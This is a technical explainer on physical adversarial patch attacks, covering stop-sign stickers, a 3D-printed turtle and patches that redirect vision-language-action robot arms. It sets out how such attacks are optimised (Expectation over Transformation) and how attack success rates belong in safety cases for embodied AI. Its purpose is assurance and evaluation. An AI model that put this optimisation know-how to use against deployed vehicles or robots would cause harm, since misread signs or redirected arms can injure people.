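# Quantitative robustness claims for physical adversarial attacks in safety cases for embodied AI

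## Physical adversarial attacks, embodied AI and safety cases

A physical adversarial attack changes the objects in a scene, rather than a digital image, to make an AI model fail. The usual form is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern of limited size that is placed on or near an object and whose colours a program has optimised to cause the failure. Such attacks matter most for embodied AI, systems that sense and act in the physical world, such as automated vehicles, drones and robot arms, because a wrong output can cause a wrong movement. Developers of these systems often have to show that they are acceptably safe in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Some want to include a figure for how often a patch would succeed. This figure usually comes from simulation, and much of the difficulty is in working out exactly what the rate measures.

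### A road sign and a robot arm

For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes most people would take for graffiti. They photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. An image classifier (a model that assigns a label to an image) output "Speed Limit 45" for all 15 photographs. It did the same for 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video shot from a car driving towards the sign.

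Robot arms now often run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), a small arm instructed to pick up a toy bee did so in all 15 trials without a patch. With a printed patch on the wall and the same instruction, it picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials.

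An attack is defined by what the attacker may change. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) allows the attacker one patch in the robot's field of view and rules out any change to the model, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. A digital attacker has far more control and can set every pixel in the exact image the model will receive, so they can tailor a tiny change to that image. Shao (2023) points out in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* that anyone who has broken into the software deeply enough to do this may no longer need to manipulate the model.

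A physical attacker cannot fully control the image the camera captures. Eykholt and colleagues list several obstacles. Distance, angle and light change as the vehicle moves, and the attacker cannot control the background. The camera may not register a very faint pattern, and printers reproduce colours with some error. These factors are all part of the conditions, meaning everything about one observation that the patch design does not fix.

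### Origins, 2016 to 2017

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether digitally altered images would still cause errors after printing. They printed clean and altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on, and ran a standard classifier on the cropped images. With their crudest method at its strongest setting, the classifier labelled 36.4% of the altered images correctly, against 79.8% of the clean ones. With a more refined method, it labelled only 1.0% correctly in digital form but 60.0% after printing and photographing. An attack's digital success rate was therefore a poor predictor of its success in print. Kurakin and colleagues called their results a lower bound because they had not tried to model the printer or the camera.

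Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put that modelling into the optimisation. Their method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), looks for an altered object that works on average over many conditions:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] \Big)$$

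Here $x$ is the original image or surface texture, and $x'$ is the version that the attacker controls. A transformation $t$ might combine a rotation of 12 degrees with some darkening and camera noise, and $T$ is the probability distribution over such transformations. The model receives the transformed image $t(x')$, and $P(y^* \mid t(x'))$ is the probability it assigns to the attacker's chosen label $y^*$. $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ denotes the average over transformations drawn from $T$. The second term penalizes visible changes, where $d$ measures the visible difference from the original and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

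The program draws a batch of transformations, applies them, and computes which way to change each colour value to raise the average. It changes the values slightly in that direction, then repeats with a new batch. For a 3D-printed turtle, $T$ included every rotation, brightness from half to double, and the kind of colour errors that 3D printers make. Out of 100 photographs of the printed turtle, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as another wrong class and 2 as a turtle. The attack succeeded less often with a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, for which 59 photographs were labelled as an espresso, 31 as another wrong class and 10 as a baseball.

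Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the demand for subtlety and optimised a sticker:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T,\; l \sim L}\big[\log P(y^* \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $X$ is a collection of images, $L$ is a distribution over places in the image, and $A$ is the operation that transforms the patch by $t$ and pastes it into image $x$ at place $l$. Because the average also runs over images, the result is a universal patch, a single design meant to work on many objects and under many conditions, so the attacker no longer needs to know the scene in advance. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence, and "toaster" with 99% confidence once the patch was placed beside the banana as a sticker. On a third-party phone app, whose model was not used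 in the optimisation, the patch worked only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

Eykholt and colleagues suspected that synthetic transformations miss some physical effects, so they also averaged over real photographs of the sign and added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Their percentages come from conditions that favoured the attack. They trained the classifiers themselves (the one in the stop-sign example distinguished 17 kinds of sign), cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it, and drove the car in a straight line at no more than 20 miles per hour. With rougher automatic cropping, the sticker attack on that classifier produced the chosen wrong label about 70% of the time.

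None of these figures describes a current system, but researchers still use the same basic method against different targets. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) optimises a single patch across several robot tasks, and the attacker chooses which object the robot will mishandle by choosing where to place the patch. *Hidden in Plain Sight* also covers an attacker who cannot inspect the model and can only submit images and instructions and observe the resulting actions.

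### Making a patch is not measuring it

EOT yields a patch. To learn how often that patch works, someone has to stop optimising, hold the design fixed, and count. Athalye and colleagues did this as a separate step, with fresh draws from $T$, and called the result adversariality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(t(x')) = y^*\}\big]$$

where $f$ is the classifier's final label and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The formula resembles the EOT objective, and people easily run the two together. But one averages log-probabilities and the other counts outcomes, and they can rank patches in opposite orders. Suppose patch A gives the target label a probability of 0.40 in every view, while some other label always gets 0.45. Patch B gives the target 0.90 in half the views and 0.10 in the rest. The average log-probability is about −0.92 for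 A and −1.20 for B, so EOT prefers A. Yet A never succeeds, and B succeeds in half the views.

A count of successes also has to be read against the distribution of conditions tested. In simulation, Athalye and colleagues made 200 adversarial objects and tested each on 100 new random poses, which gave a mean adversariality of 83.4%. That figure applies to $T$, the distribution they had chosen for making the objects, and they state that EOT gives no guarantees outside it. An assessor wants to know about the deployment distribution, meaning the conditions, with their true frequencies, under which the fielded system would meet a patch. The turtle's 82% is a share of those 100 photographs, and it is hard to say what larger population it estimates. The photographer walked around the object, and Athalye and colleagues declined to call the viewpoints random because nobody had sampled them from any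 distribution.

Yuan and Zhang (2026) make the same distinction in *AdvScene* for patches in real scenes. They argue that EOT and similar techniques improve how attackers generate patches but do not solve the evaluation problem, because a deployed patch stays fixed while the camera's path and the surroundings vary.

### The attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases handled correctly without the patch that fail when the patch is present. Eykholt and colleagues give a formula that, for failures of any kind, amounts to

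$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{f(x_i) = y_i \;\text{and}\; f(x_i^{p}) \neq y_i\}}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{f(x_i) = y_i\}}$$

Each $i$ indexes a pair of pictures taken from the same distance and angle, $x_i$ without the patch and $x_i^{p}$ with it, and $y_i$ is the correct label.

Cases that already fail without the patch are excluded from both lines, since the patch cannot have caused those failures. The correction can be large. In one batch, Kurakin and colleagues used only images that the classifier got right in digital form, but it got 18.2% of the clean images wrong after they were printed and photographed. Without the exclusion, a patch with no effect would have had a "success rate" of 18.2% on that batch.

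Signs that the system misses even without a patch are still a hazard, although the attack success rate (ASR) excludes them. If a system misses 20% of unpatched signs and a patch has an ASR of 10% on the rest, the system misses 28% of patched signs, assuming the patch corrects none of the original misses. A safety case needs both the ASR and the overall miss rate on patched signs.

The exclusion also doesn't prove that the optimised pattern caused the failure. Any piece of paper taped to a sign hides part of it, which can itself cause a failure. Brown and colleagues therefore also tested an ordinary picture of a toaster, which was much less effective than their patch. Net attack success accounts for this effect by subtracting the rate measured with a harmless control patch of the same size from the ASR. Yuan and Zhang's "attack gain" instead subtracts the failure rate of the scene with no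 patch, which removes the effect of difficult views but not the effect of covering something up.

Published rates also differ in what counts as a failure. Many include only targeted success, where the model outputs the attacker's chosen label. Eykholt and colleagues report 73.3% for a Right Turn sign, or 11 of 15 positions, but the classifier output a different wrong sign in the other four, so it was wrong in all 15. Counting every misclassification also raises the turtle's rate from 82% to 98%. Misreading a sign is dangerous for a vehicle whether or not the error is the one the attacker intended, so the larger figure is normally the one to use for safety purposes.

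### What a safety case contains

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it, evidence supporting the argument, and the context in which all of this holds. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, stress that test reports alone are not enough for automated vehicles. Developers also need to argue explicitly how the evidence shows the absence of unreasonable risk, which is how road-vehicle standards define safety. An important part of the context is the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is designed to operate, such as road types, speeds, weather and light.

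A small invented example, with the context written into the claim:

- Claim: on urban roads in daylight at up to 50 km/h, the vehicle stops at a stop sign carrying a printed adversarial patch in at least 98% of approaches.
- Argument: the vehicle fails to stop only if it fails to recognise the sign, and tests across these conditions show how often patches cause that.
- Evidence: 5,000 simulated approaches with optimised patches, and 200 real approaches to printed ones.

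*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term "defeater" for a stated reason why the evidence might not support the claim. In the example, one defeater might be that all 200 real approaches used patches from one printer. Another might be that a more patient attacker could have found a better pattern. The claim also depends heavily on what counts as a "patch", so it should define the word.

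### Why an attacker fits badly

Safety engineers are used to assigning failure probabilities to hardware, because components wear out at rates that tests can estimate and engineers can combine. Software fails systematically, in the same way whenever the same circumstances recur, so existing safety standards set no probability targets for it, as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) explains. The paper nevertheless defends using probabilities for machine-learned components, because some systematic faults will remain in them and testers can estimate how likely operation is to activate one. This seems reasonable as long as the inputs come from ordinary use, but a patch attacker searches for inputs that ordinary use would almost never supply.

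Attacks also undermine the assumption that unlikely events are random and independent of one another. Safety analysts may make this assumption, but *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle* (2015) objects that an attacker might create any pattern of such events at will. Suppose two cameras each misread a sign once in a thousand frames. If the errors are independent, both cameras misread it together once in a million frames. If the cameras run similar models, a patch in view of both could make them fail together nearly every time. Average success rates can also understate the risk, because the attacker chooses the location. A patch that succeeds in 5% of approaches across a city might succeed in most approaches at one junction.

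Including security in a safety case is no longer very controversial. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) is subtitled "If it's not secure, it's not safe". *Security-informed safety*, guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), repeats the phrase and says that a safety case that ignores security is incomplete. How to build the combined argument is less settled. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), still found little guidance on how to structure it.

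Nobody can measure on a test track how often attacks will happen. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) observes that a lack of motive, rather than of means, often explains why no attack has occurred, and that motives can change suddenly. It adds that a transparent safety argument shows potential attackers the system's weaknesses. An attack success rate avoids the question of motive because it estimates how often the system fails given that somebody has put up a patch of the kind tested. To get an overall accident rate, an assessor would have to multiply it by the frequency of such attacks, for which there is usually no defensible figure.

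## Stating a robustness claim that a number can support

No test could show that "robust to physical attacks" is false, because the phrase includes no criterion for failure. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard for safety cases and similar arguments, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within stated limits. A claim can also include the period and conditions in which it applies, and limits on uncertainty. For patch attacks, the property is a failure rate, which has no single value until the developer specifies the system, the attacker, the patch and the conditions.

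### A bad claim and a complete one

Suppose a developer writes:

> The vehicle's perception is robust to physical adversarial attacks, with 98% success across varied lighting and viewing angles.

This could be true of a vehicle that a competent attacker can fool almost every time, if the 98% came from weak patches. An assessor could check the following version:

> Perception release 4.2, with the production front camera, recognises stop signs early enough for the vehicle to stop. It fails to do so in at most 2% of the approaches in which it would otherwise succeed when any one of the 40 printed patches in test set P is on the sign. Each patch measures at most 30 by 30 cm and lies flat on the face of the sign. The attacker optimises each patch with full access to the model, but fixes the design without knowing the conditions of any particular approach. The approaches take place on dry urban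 roads in daylight at up to 50 km/h, and conditions occur with the frequencies given in Annex C. The bound holds with 95% confidence for all 40 patches together, until the software, the camera or the sign design changes.

It is much longer, but every part that the short version omits can change the number.

**System and function.** *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes roof decals designed to stop overhead drone cameras from recognising a vehicle. Compared with idealised colours, colours limited to those the researchers' own printer could produce made the attack stronger on three of six segmentation models (which label every pixel) and weaker on two of four detectors (which draw boxes around objects). A result for one model is therefore a poor guide to another, and a retrained release is in effect another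 model.

Most of the raw detection failures that Shrestha and colleagues recorded came from having any object on the roof. Against a control decal of the same size, no detector showed a net attack success above 0.026. The stop-sign claim still uses the ordinary attack success rate, because missing a sign is just as dangerous when the paper on it merely covers it up. The claim must also specify whether failures are counted per frame or per approach. This one counts them per approach, because a vehicle can misread several frames and still stop in time.

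The attacker in the decal study had full ("white-box") access to one segmentation model and one detector. For the other models, Shrestha and colleagues measured transfer, which is whether a patch optimised on one model also works on another. A low transfer rate supports a robustness claim only for attackers who do not have the model under test. If the model's weights leak, the claim no longer covers the likely attacker.

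A robustness claim can't give a useful bound without limiting patch size, because a large enough sheet of paper would hide the whole sign. Placement limits matter too. Shrestha and colleagues required the decal to fit on one flat panel of the truck, because a design stretching across the cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed might work in a simulation but couldn't be physically attached. Their decal was 2 metres wide and each image pixel covered 5.6 cm, so it spanned only about 36 pixels in the image.

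A robustness claim needs to state how often each viewing angle was tested, not just that the angles varied. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, and photographed them from many positions. From less than a metre away, the attack succeeded in 62.57% of the photographs taken within 15 degrees of straight on and in 0.19% of those taken from beyond 45 degrees. The overall success rate was 45.26%, but it would have been lower for the same patches if more of the close-range photographs had been taken from the side.

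The 95% confidence level describes the method for calculating the bound. If the test campaign were repeated many times, at least 95% of the bounds would be no lower than the true rate. Shrestha and colleagues' trial with printed decals shows why developers should state a bound even when a test finds no effect. The trial did not detect any transfer from simulation to the real world, but the upper confidence bound was 0.133 and the simulated rate was 0.121. The result is therefore compatible with a decal that works as well in print as in simulation, which a report of "no effect" alone would have hidden.

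### Four claims from one formula

Let $S(d,t)$ equal 1 if patch $d$ succeeds under conditions $t$, and 0 if it does not. A patch's rate is the average of $S$ over the conditions:

$$p(d) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[S(d,t)\big]$$

For a safety case, $T$ should be the deployment distribution. Yuan and Zhang use the same kind of indicator and call the conditions in which it equals 1 the patch's "operational envelope". The rate $p(d)$ is then the probability that an encounter falls inside the envelope.

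The formula gives the rate for one patch, and a safety case has to cover more than one. Let $D_{\text{test}}$ be the patches that the developer tested, $D$ all the patches that the attacker is allowed to use, and $b$ the bound. Four different claims are possible, and developers could describe any of them as "the attack success rate is at most $b$":

- **Tested patches:** no patch in the test set has a rate above the bound, $\max_{d \in D_{\text{test}}} p(d) \le b$.
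- **Best single patch:** no allowed patch has a rate above the bound, whether or not anybody has tried it, $\max_{d \in D} p(d) \le b$.
- **Best patch for known conditions:** the bound holds even if the attacker sees the conditions before choosing a patch, $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\max_{d \in D} S(d,t)\big] \le b$.
- **Every patch, every condition:** no allowed patch ever succeeds, $S(d,t) = 0$ for all $d$ in $D$ and all possible $t$.

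A small example shows how they differ. Suppose it is sunny half the time and shady the rest, and an attacker can make only three patches. Patch A succeeds only in sun, patch B only in shade, and patch C never.

| | Sun (half the time) | Shade (half the time) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | succeeds | fails | 50% |
| Patch B | fails | succeeds | 50% |
| Patch C | fails | fails | 0% |
| Attacker who chooses after seeing the weather | succeeds (A) | succeeds (B) | 100% |

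A developer who tested only patch C could truthfully report an attack success rate of 0% for the tested patches. The most effective single patch succeeds 50% of the time, and an attacker who sees the weather before choosing a patch succeeds 100% of the time. The claim that every patch fails in every condition is false, because a single success refutes it.

The 50% and the 100% come from the same successes and failures. They differ only in the order of two operations. For the best single patch, the assessor averages over conditions first and then picks the best patch. For known conditions, the assessor picks the best patch in each condition and then averages. The second order can never give a lower figure, because in any condition the best patch for that condition does at least as well as any fixed patch, and averaging preserves this. Hence:

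$$\max_{d \in D_{\text{test}}} p(d) \;\le\; \max_{d \in D} p(d) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\max_{d \in D} S(d,t)\Big] \;\le\; \max_{d \in D,\, t} S(d,t)$$

A proven upper bound on any quantity in this chain also bounds the quantities to its left, but not those to its right. Testing gives direct evidence only about the leftmost quantity. One tested patch with a rate above $b$ refutes the claim that the best single patch has a rate of at most $b$, but confirming that claim also requires an argument that no untested patch would do much better.

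Developers can weaken even the claim about tested patches by reporting the average success rate across patches instead of the maximum. If 99 patches succeed in 1% of approaches and one succeeds in 60%, the average is about 1.6%, but an attacker would use the patch that succeeds in 60%.

The claim about every patch and every condition does not depend on how common the conditions are. A patch that works only when the sun is at one angle, in one approach out of a million, makes that claim false but barely affects the other three. Developers who want to make this claim usually need a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee covering a stated set of attacks.

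### What the attacker knows before choosing

The right claim depends on when the attacker must choose a patch design. Someone who glues a sticker to a sign and leaves has to use one patch for all weather. Yuan and Zhang assume this kind of attacker and exclude patches on displays that change over time. An attacker who returns every morning can swap stickers to suit the forecast. But nobody can know the camera noise in a future frame, so the claim for fully known conditions is stricter than it needs to be for any real attacker.

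Most realistic attackers fall somewhere in between. If $w$ is the part of the conditions that the attacker sees beforehand, their best achievable rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{d \in D}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[S(d,t) \mid w\big]\Big]$$

where the inner average runs over whatever remains unknown once $w$ is given. In the sun-and-shade example, let $w$ be a forecast that is right 80% of the time for both kinds of weather. The attacker puts up patch A when the forecast is sun and patch B when it is shade, and succeeds 80% of the time. With no forecast the formula gives 50%, and with a perfect one it gives 100%.

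When the attacker chooses a condition, such as the junction, the assessor should take the worst case over the permitted sites. The assessor can weight the remaining conditions, such as the speed of the approaching vehicle, by how often they naturally occur.

Researchers study how much this knowledge helps with real models by comparing universal patches with patches fitted to single images. The complete claim above doesn't depend on the answer because it covers only 40 fixed designs. That makes it easier to support, but the safety case then needs a justification for treating those 40 as representative of what an attacker would use.

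### From "given an attack" to "per hour"

All four claims are conditional on somebody having put up a patch. Safety engineers often want harm per hour of operation instead, which needs two more factors:

$$h = \lambda \cdot p \cdot c$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of times per hour the vehicle meets a patch, $p$ is the probability that the patch causes the failure, and $c$ is the probability that the failure leads to harm. If $p = 0.02$, $c = 0.1$, and the vehicle meets a patched sign once every 10,000 hours, the expected rate is $2 \times 10^{-7}$ harmful events per hour. If it meets one every 100 hours, the rate is $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a hundred times higher, even though the test results are the same.

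The frequency $\lambda$ depends on attackers' decisions. Hamon and Junklewitz examined altered traffic signs for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They say the likelihood of such attacks is hard to estimate, and they find no empirical support for models of the attackers' motives. Some researchers doubt that anyone would use these attacks, since cruder changes to a sign may cause the same misreading.

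The attack frequency $\lambda$ depends on the success rate $p$. People copy attacks that work, so a system with a high success rate may attract more of them. A developer who multiplies last year's attack frequency by this year's success rate implicitly assumes that attackers will not respond to what they learn.

The formula is more useful when solved for $\lambda$. Suppose the developer will accept $10^{-7}$ harmful events per hour from patched signs. With $p$ and $c$ as before, $\lambda$ must stay below $5 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, or one patch in 20,000 hours. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive two hours a day covers 20,000 hours daily, so the limit is about one patch a day across the fleet. The developer can monitor whether the fleet stays below this limit, though the limit doesn't predict what attackers will do. The monitoring has to find patches that fooled the vehicles as well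 as those that didn't, or it will undercount the ones that can cause harm.

### Rating how hard the attack is

Cybersecurity engineers in the car industry often avoid the frequency problem by rating how difficult an attack would be. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, they rate the feasibility of each attack path as very low, low, medium or high, then combine that rating with the severity of the damage to get a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard leaves the rating method open but describes three examples in an annex. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examines all three. It studies attacks on vehicle electronics, but the problems it identifies are also relevant to patches.

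The simplest of the three methods looks only at the attacker's route. An attack over a network rates high, and one that needs physical access rates very low, whatever the target. Another method uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scheme for scoring security flaws. It multiplies a constant by four weights:

$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U$$

The weights stand for the attack route ($V$), the attack complexity ($C$), the privileges required ($P$) and whether a user has to do something ($U$). For physical access, $V$ is 0.20 and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so $E$ cannot exceed 0.91. Any score up to 1.05 rates as very low. With either method, a physical attack therefore gets the lowest rating before anyone has looked at the system. Sticking paper on a public sign may not count as physical access to the vehicle, but if an analyst decides that it does,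 the attack rates very low even though anyone could print the sticker and put it up.

The third method, based on "attack potential", adds up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the system, window of opportunity and equipment. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table applies the standard's example values to a hypothetical patch attack twice, once for the person who develops the patch and once for someone who downloads the finished design.

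| Factor | Developer of the patch | Points | Person who copies it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to six months | 17 | up to a day | 0 |
| Expertise | expert | 6 | layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | confidential | 7 | public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | easy | 1 | easy | 1 |
| Equipment | standard | 0 | standard | 0 |
| **Total and rating** | **very low** | **31** | **high** | **1** |

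One upload moves the rating from one end of the scale to the other without any change to the vehicle. Breier and Hou found a similar swing for an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a chip's start-up or update check. It scored 27 points (very low) for the first attacker and 11, 15 or 21 points (high, medium or low) for followers, depending on their access to the vehicle. With major damage, the risk value for the same attack ranged from 1 to 4.

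Practitioners have also complained about this. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) discusses the difficulty of getting realistic and consistent ratings from the standard. According to Breier and Hou, it found that analysts understand "window of opportunity" in very different ways. Measuring effort directly does not fully solve the problem. *RMF* (Schröder and Breier, 2024) reports that corrupting a road-sign classifier by tampering with its training images took 21 steps and about 1,037 seconds, and it also recorded processor and memory use. Schröder and Breier found no sound way to combine these measurements into one value for effort.

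Hamon and Junklewitz tried to carry out GRAPHITE, a published attack that generates patches for traffic signs. They split feasibility into reproducibility (whether an analyst can get the published method to work) and applicability (whether it still works in real conditions). GRAPHITE's developers had reported an average success rate of 77.53% over simulated transformations. Hamon and Junklewitz got 75.37% with the same kinds of transformation but only 54.97% with a different set. In a further simulation, the rate fell from 70% to 7% when they rotated and recoloured the patch, made the image brighter and more saturated, and changed the perspective. Even in a laboratory, they could not find a dependable way to produce robust printed patches, and they concluded that this difficulty would currently lower the threat assessment.

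That is better evidence than a points table, but it still measures the state of the attackers' tools. Much of the effort went into missing settings and faults in the published code, which someone could fix at any time. Under Breier and Hou's rules for hardware, which guard against relying on such obstacles, analysts should rate the attack for a follower who reproduces a known method, unless evidence shows that each new target requires the hard work again. They should also give no credit for the system's supposed resistance until the required evidence exists. Both rules seem right for patches, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and a universal patch is just an image file.

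A feasibility rating can complement a success rate if both refer to the same attack. "Patch attacks have low feasibility" is as vague as "robust to physical attacks", because almost anyone can make a patch that works occasionally. A more testable claim is "For an attacker without access to the model, producing a patch that succeeds in more than 2% of approaches has low feasibility or below." To support this claim, the developer would need evidence from people who had seriously tried to make such a patch, including how long they spent and what they knew about the model. ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a companion document to ISO/SAE 21434, introduces a similar idea called targeted attack feasibility, the rating that a system should reach once its protections are in place.

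## Choosing the physical conditions and how often each occurs

The stop-sign claim above relies on an annex that gives the frequency of each condition. Those frequencies can change the result even if every measurement is correct, as Wiesbrock (2026) shows in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with a hypothetical pet classifier. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on random photographs of German cats and dogs would be 90.7%. The result of a patch test can depend in the same way on the mix of distances, light and weather.

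### The factors and who controls them

Nature determines some physical conditions, the system's design fixes others, and the attacker can choose the rest. Many conditions depend on more than one of these.

| Factor | What to measure | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and apparent size | metres; width of the patch in image pixels | system (camera, route); attacker (patch size, site) |
| Horizontal and vertical angle | degrees away from a straight-on view | system (camera position, route); attacker (site) |
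| Light level and direction | lux at the patch; height and compass direction of the sun in degrees | nature; attacker (site, hour) |
| Shadow | share of the patch in shade; ratio of sunlit to shaded lux | nature; attacker (site, hour) |
| Weather | rain in mm per hour; visibility in metres | nature; attacker (day) |
| Print colour | colour difference between design and print | attacker |
| Gloss and bending | gloss units; radius of the curve in cm | attacker, then wear and weather |
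| Motion blur | length of the smear in pixels | system (speed, exposure time) |
| Exposure and compression | milliseconds and gain; bit rate or quality setting | system |
| Background | no natural unit; categories or real photographs | attacker (site); nature |

Distance in metres means little without the camera. If $s$ is the width of the patch, $d$ its distance, $\theta$ the horizontal angle and $f$ the camera's focal length expressed in pixels, the patch's width in the image is about

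$$w = \frac{f\, s \cos\theta}{d}$$

With $f = 1{,}500$, a 30 cm patch is 15 pixels wide from 30 metres and 45 pixels wide from 10 metres. At an angle of 60 degrees, both widths halve. As the patch shrinks in the image, fine detail disappears first. Shrestha and colleagues designed a roof decal with a grid of 256 by 256 coloured cells, but from the air, each image pixel spanned about seven cells in a row, so the sensor would average them.

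Test conditions need to specify the direction of the light as well as its level, because a sign with the sun behind it is in shade while the sky around it is bright. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) define measurable weather classes for an automated parking system in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. Rain is heavy at 7.7 mm per hour or more, and the densest class of fog has a visibility below 60 metres. They choose the factors by starting from a hazard, such as failing to detect an obstacle, and tracing its possible causes back to operating conditions. A developer could use the same method to justify leaving a factor out.

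An attacker has a lot of control over print error, even though it looks like random noise. They can choose the printer, measure its colours and reprint a bad copy. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and compared colours using CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look. An attacker can also buy matt paper and a stiff backing. Assessors should therefore test the materials a careful attacker would choose, rather than an average over all printers and papers.

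The developer can read exposure and compression settings from the camera and calculate much of the motion blur. A drone flying at 10 metres per second with an exposure of 10 milliseconds moves 10 cm while the shutter is open. If each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, the blur is about 1.8 pixels long.

Background is hard to quantify but can matter a lot. Yuan and Zhang optimised patches in one scene and tried them in others containing the same kind of object, such as a different book on a different table. The rate at which the model output the attacker's label fell almost to the rate with no patch. The objects changed along with the background, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

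### What recent evaluations varied

Published tests cover very different conditions. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, displayed patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard people, which eliminates print error. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, had people wear printed patches. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) covers printed patches on and around vehicles. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, simulated a car approaching a stop sign, at first with parked vehicles obscuring the sign and later with patches and graffiti as well. The table gives the conditions in their first set of simulations.

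| Evaluation | Distance | Angle | Light and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagley and colleagues | 2 to 9 m | ±45° horizontal, ±20° vertical | controlled laboratory light |
| Yan and colleagues | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | −30°, 0° and +30° | not a tested factor |
| *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* | about 40 and 60 m above ground | aerial views | direct sun and shade |
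| Yuan and Zhang, printed patches | under 1 m to over 3 m | 0° to over 45° | not a tested factor |
| Vassilev and colleagues, simulation | continuous approach at 30 mph | straight road | cloud, rain and fog each at 0, 33 and 67%; sun at −10°, 23° and 57° |

These choices limit which published results a developer can reuse. Yan and colleagues describe 0.5 to 1.5 metres as covering near to far range for surveillance, and they ran 20 trials at each of nine combinations of distance and angle. A car at 30 mph crosses that whole range in 0.07 seconds and, by Vassilev and colleagues' formula, needs about 26 metres to stop on a dry road. A success rate measured at 1.5 metres therefore has almost no bearing on whether the car would stop in time.

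### Four sources for the distribution

The easiest option is to copy the ranges from the code that researchers used to optimise their patches, and sample evenly within them. Yuan and Zhang's default settings multiply brightness by 0.75 to 1.25, rotate the image by up to 20 degrees in either direction and scale it by 0.7 to 1.25. Using such ranges also makes results easier to compare with published ones.

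The default ranges were designed to produce strong patches, though. Yuan and Zhang found that patches optimised with rotations of up to 5 degrees and brightness changes of up to 5% worked only slightly better across views than patches optimised without transformations. The default ranges helped a lot, and wider ones brought no consistent gain. These results help in choosing ranges for optimisation, but they don't show how often each condition occurs on the road, where signs are seldom tilted by 20 degrees. A brightness multiplier also has no fixed equivalent in lux, because the camera adjusts its exposure as the light changes.

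The developer has already committed to the limits of the operational design domain, which exclude conditions in which the system should not be operating. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calls for a well-defined, validated domain from which developers can sample their data. However, the limits don't specify how often each condition occurs. "Daylight" includes both noon and the minutes after sunrise, and a developer who samples every height of the sun equally often is making an extra assumption and has to defend it. The limits can also depend on one another. When Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derived limits automatically from simulation results, the permitted level of vehicle lighting changed with the angle of the sun.

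Operational logs from a fleet show how often conditions really occur and which ones occur together. Yuan and Zhang's tests on Waymo driving scenes show why such data is valuable. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so it never sees the sign equally from all directions, and the adversarial patches were more successful on one side of the original view than on the other.

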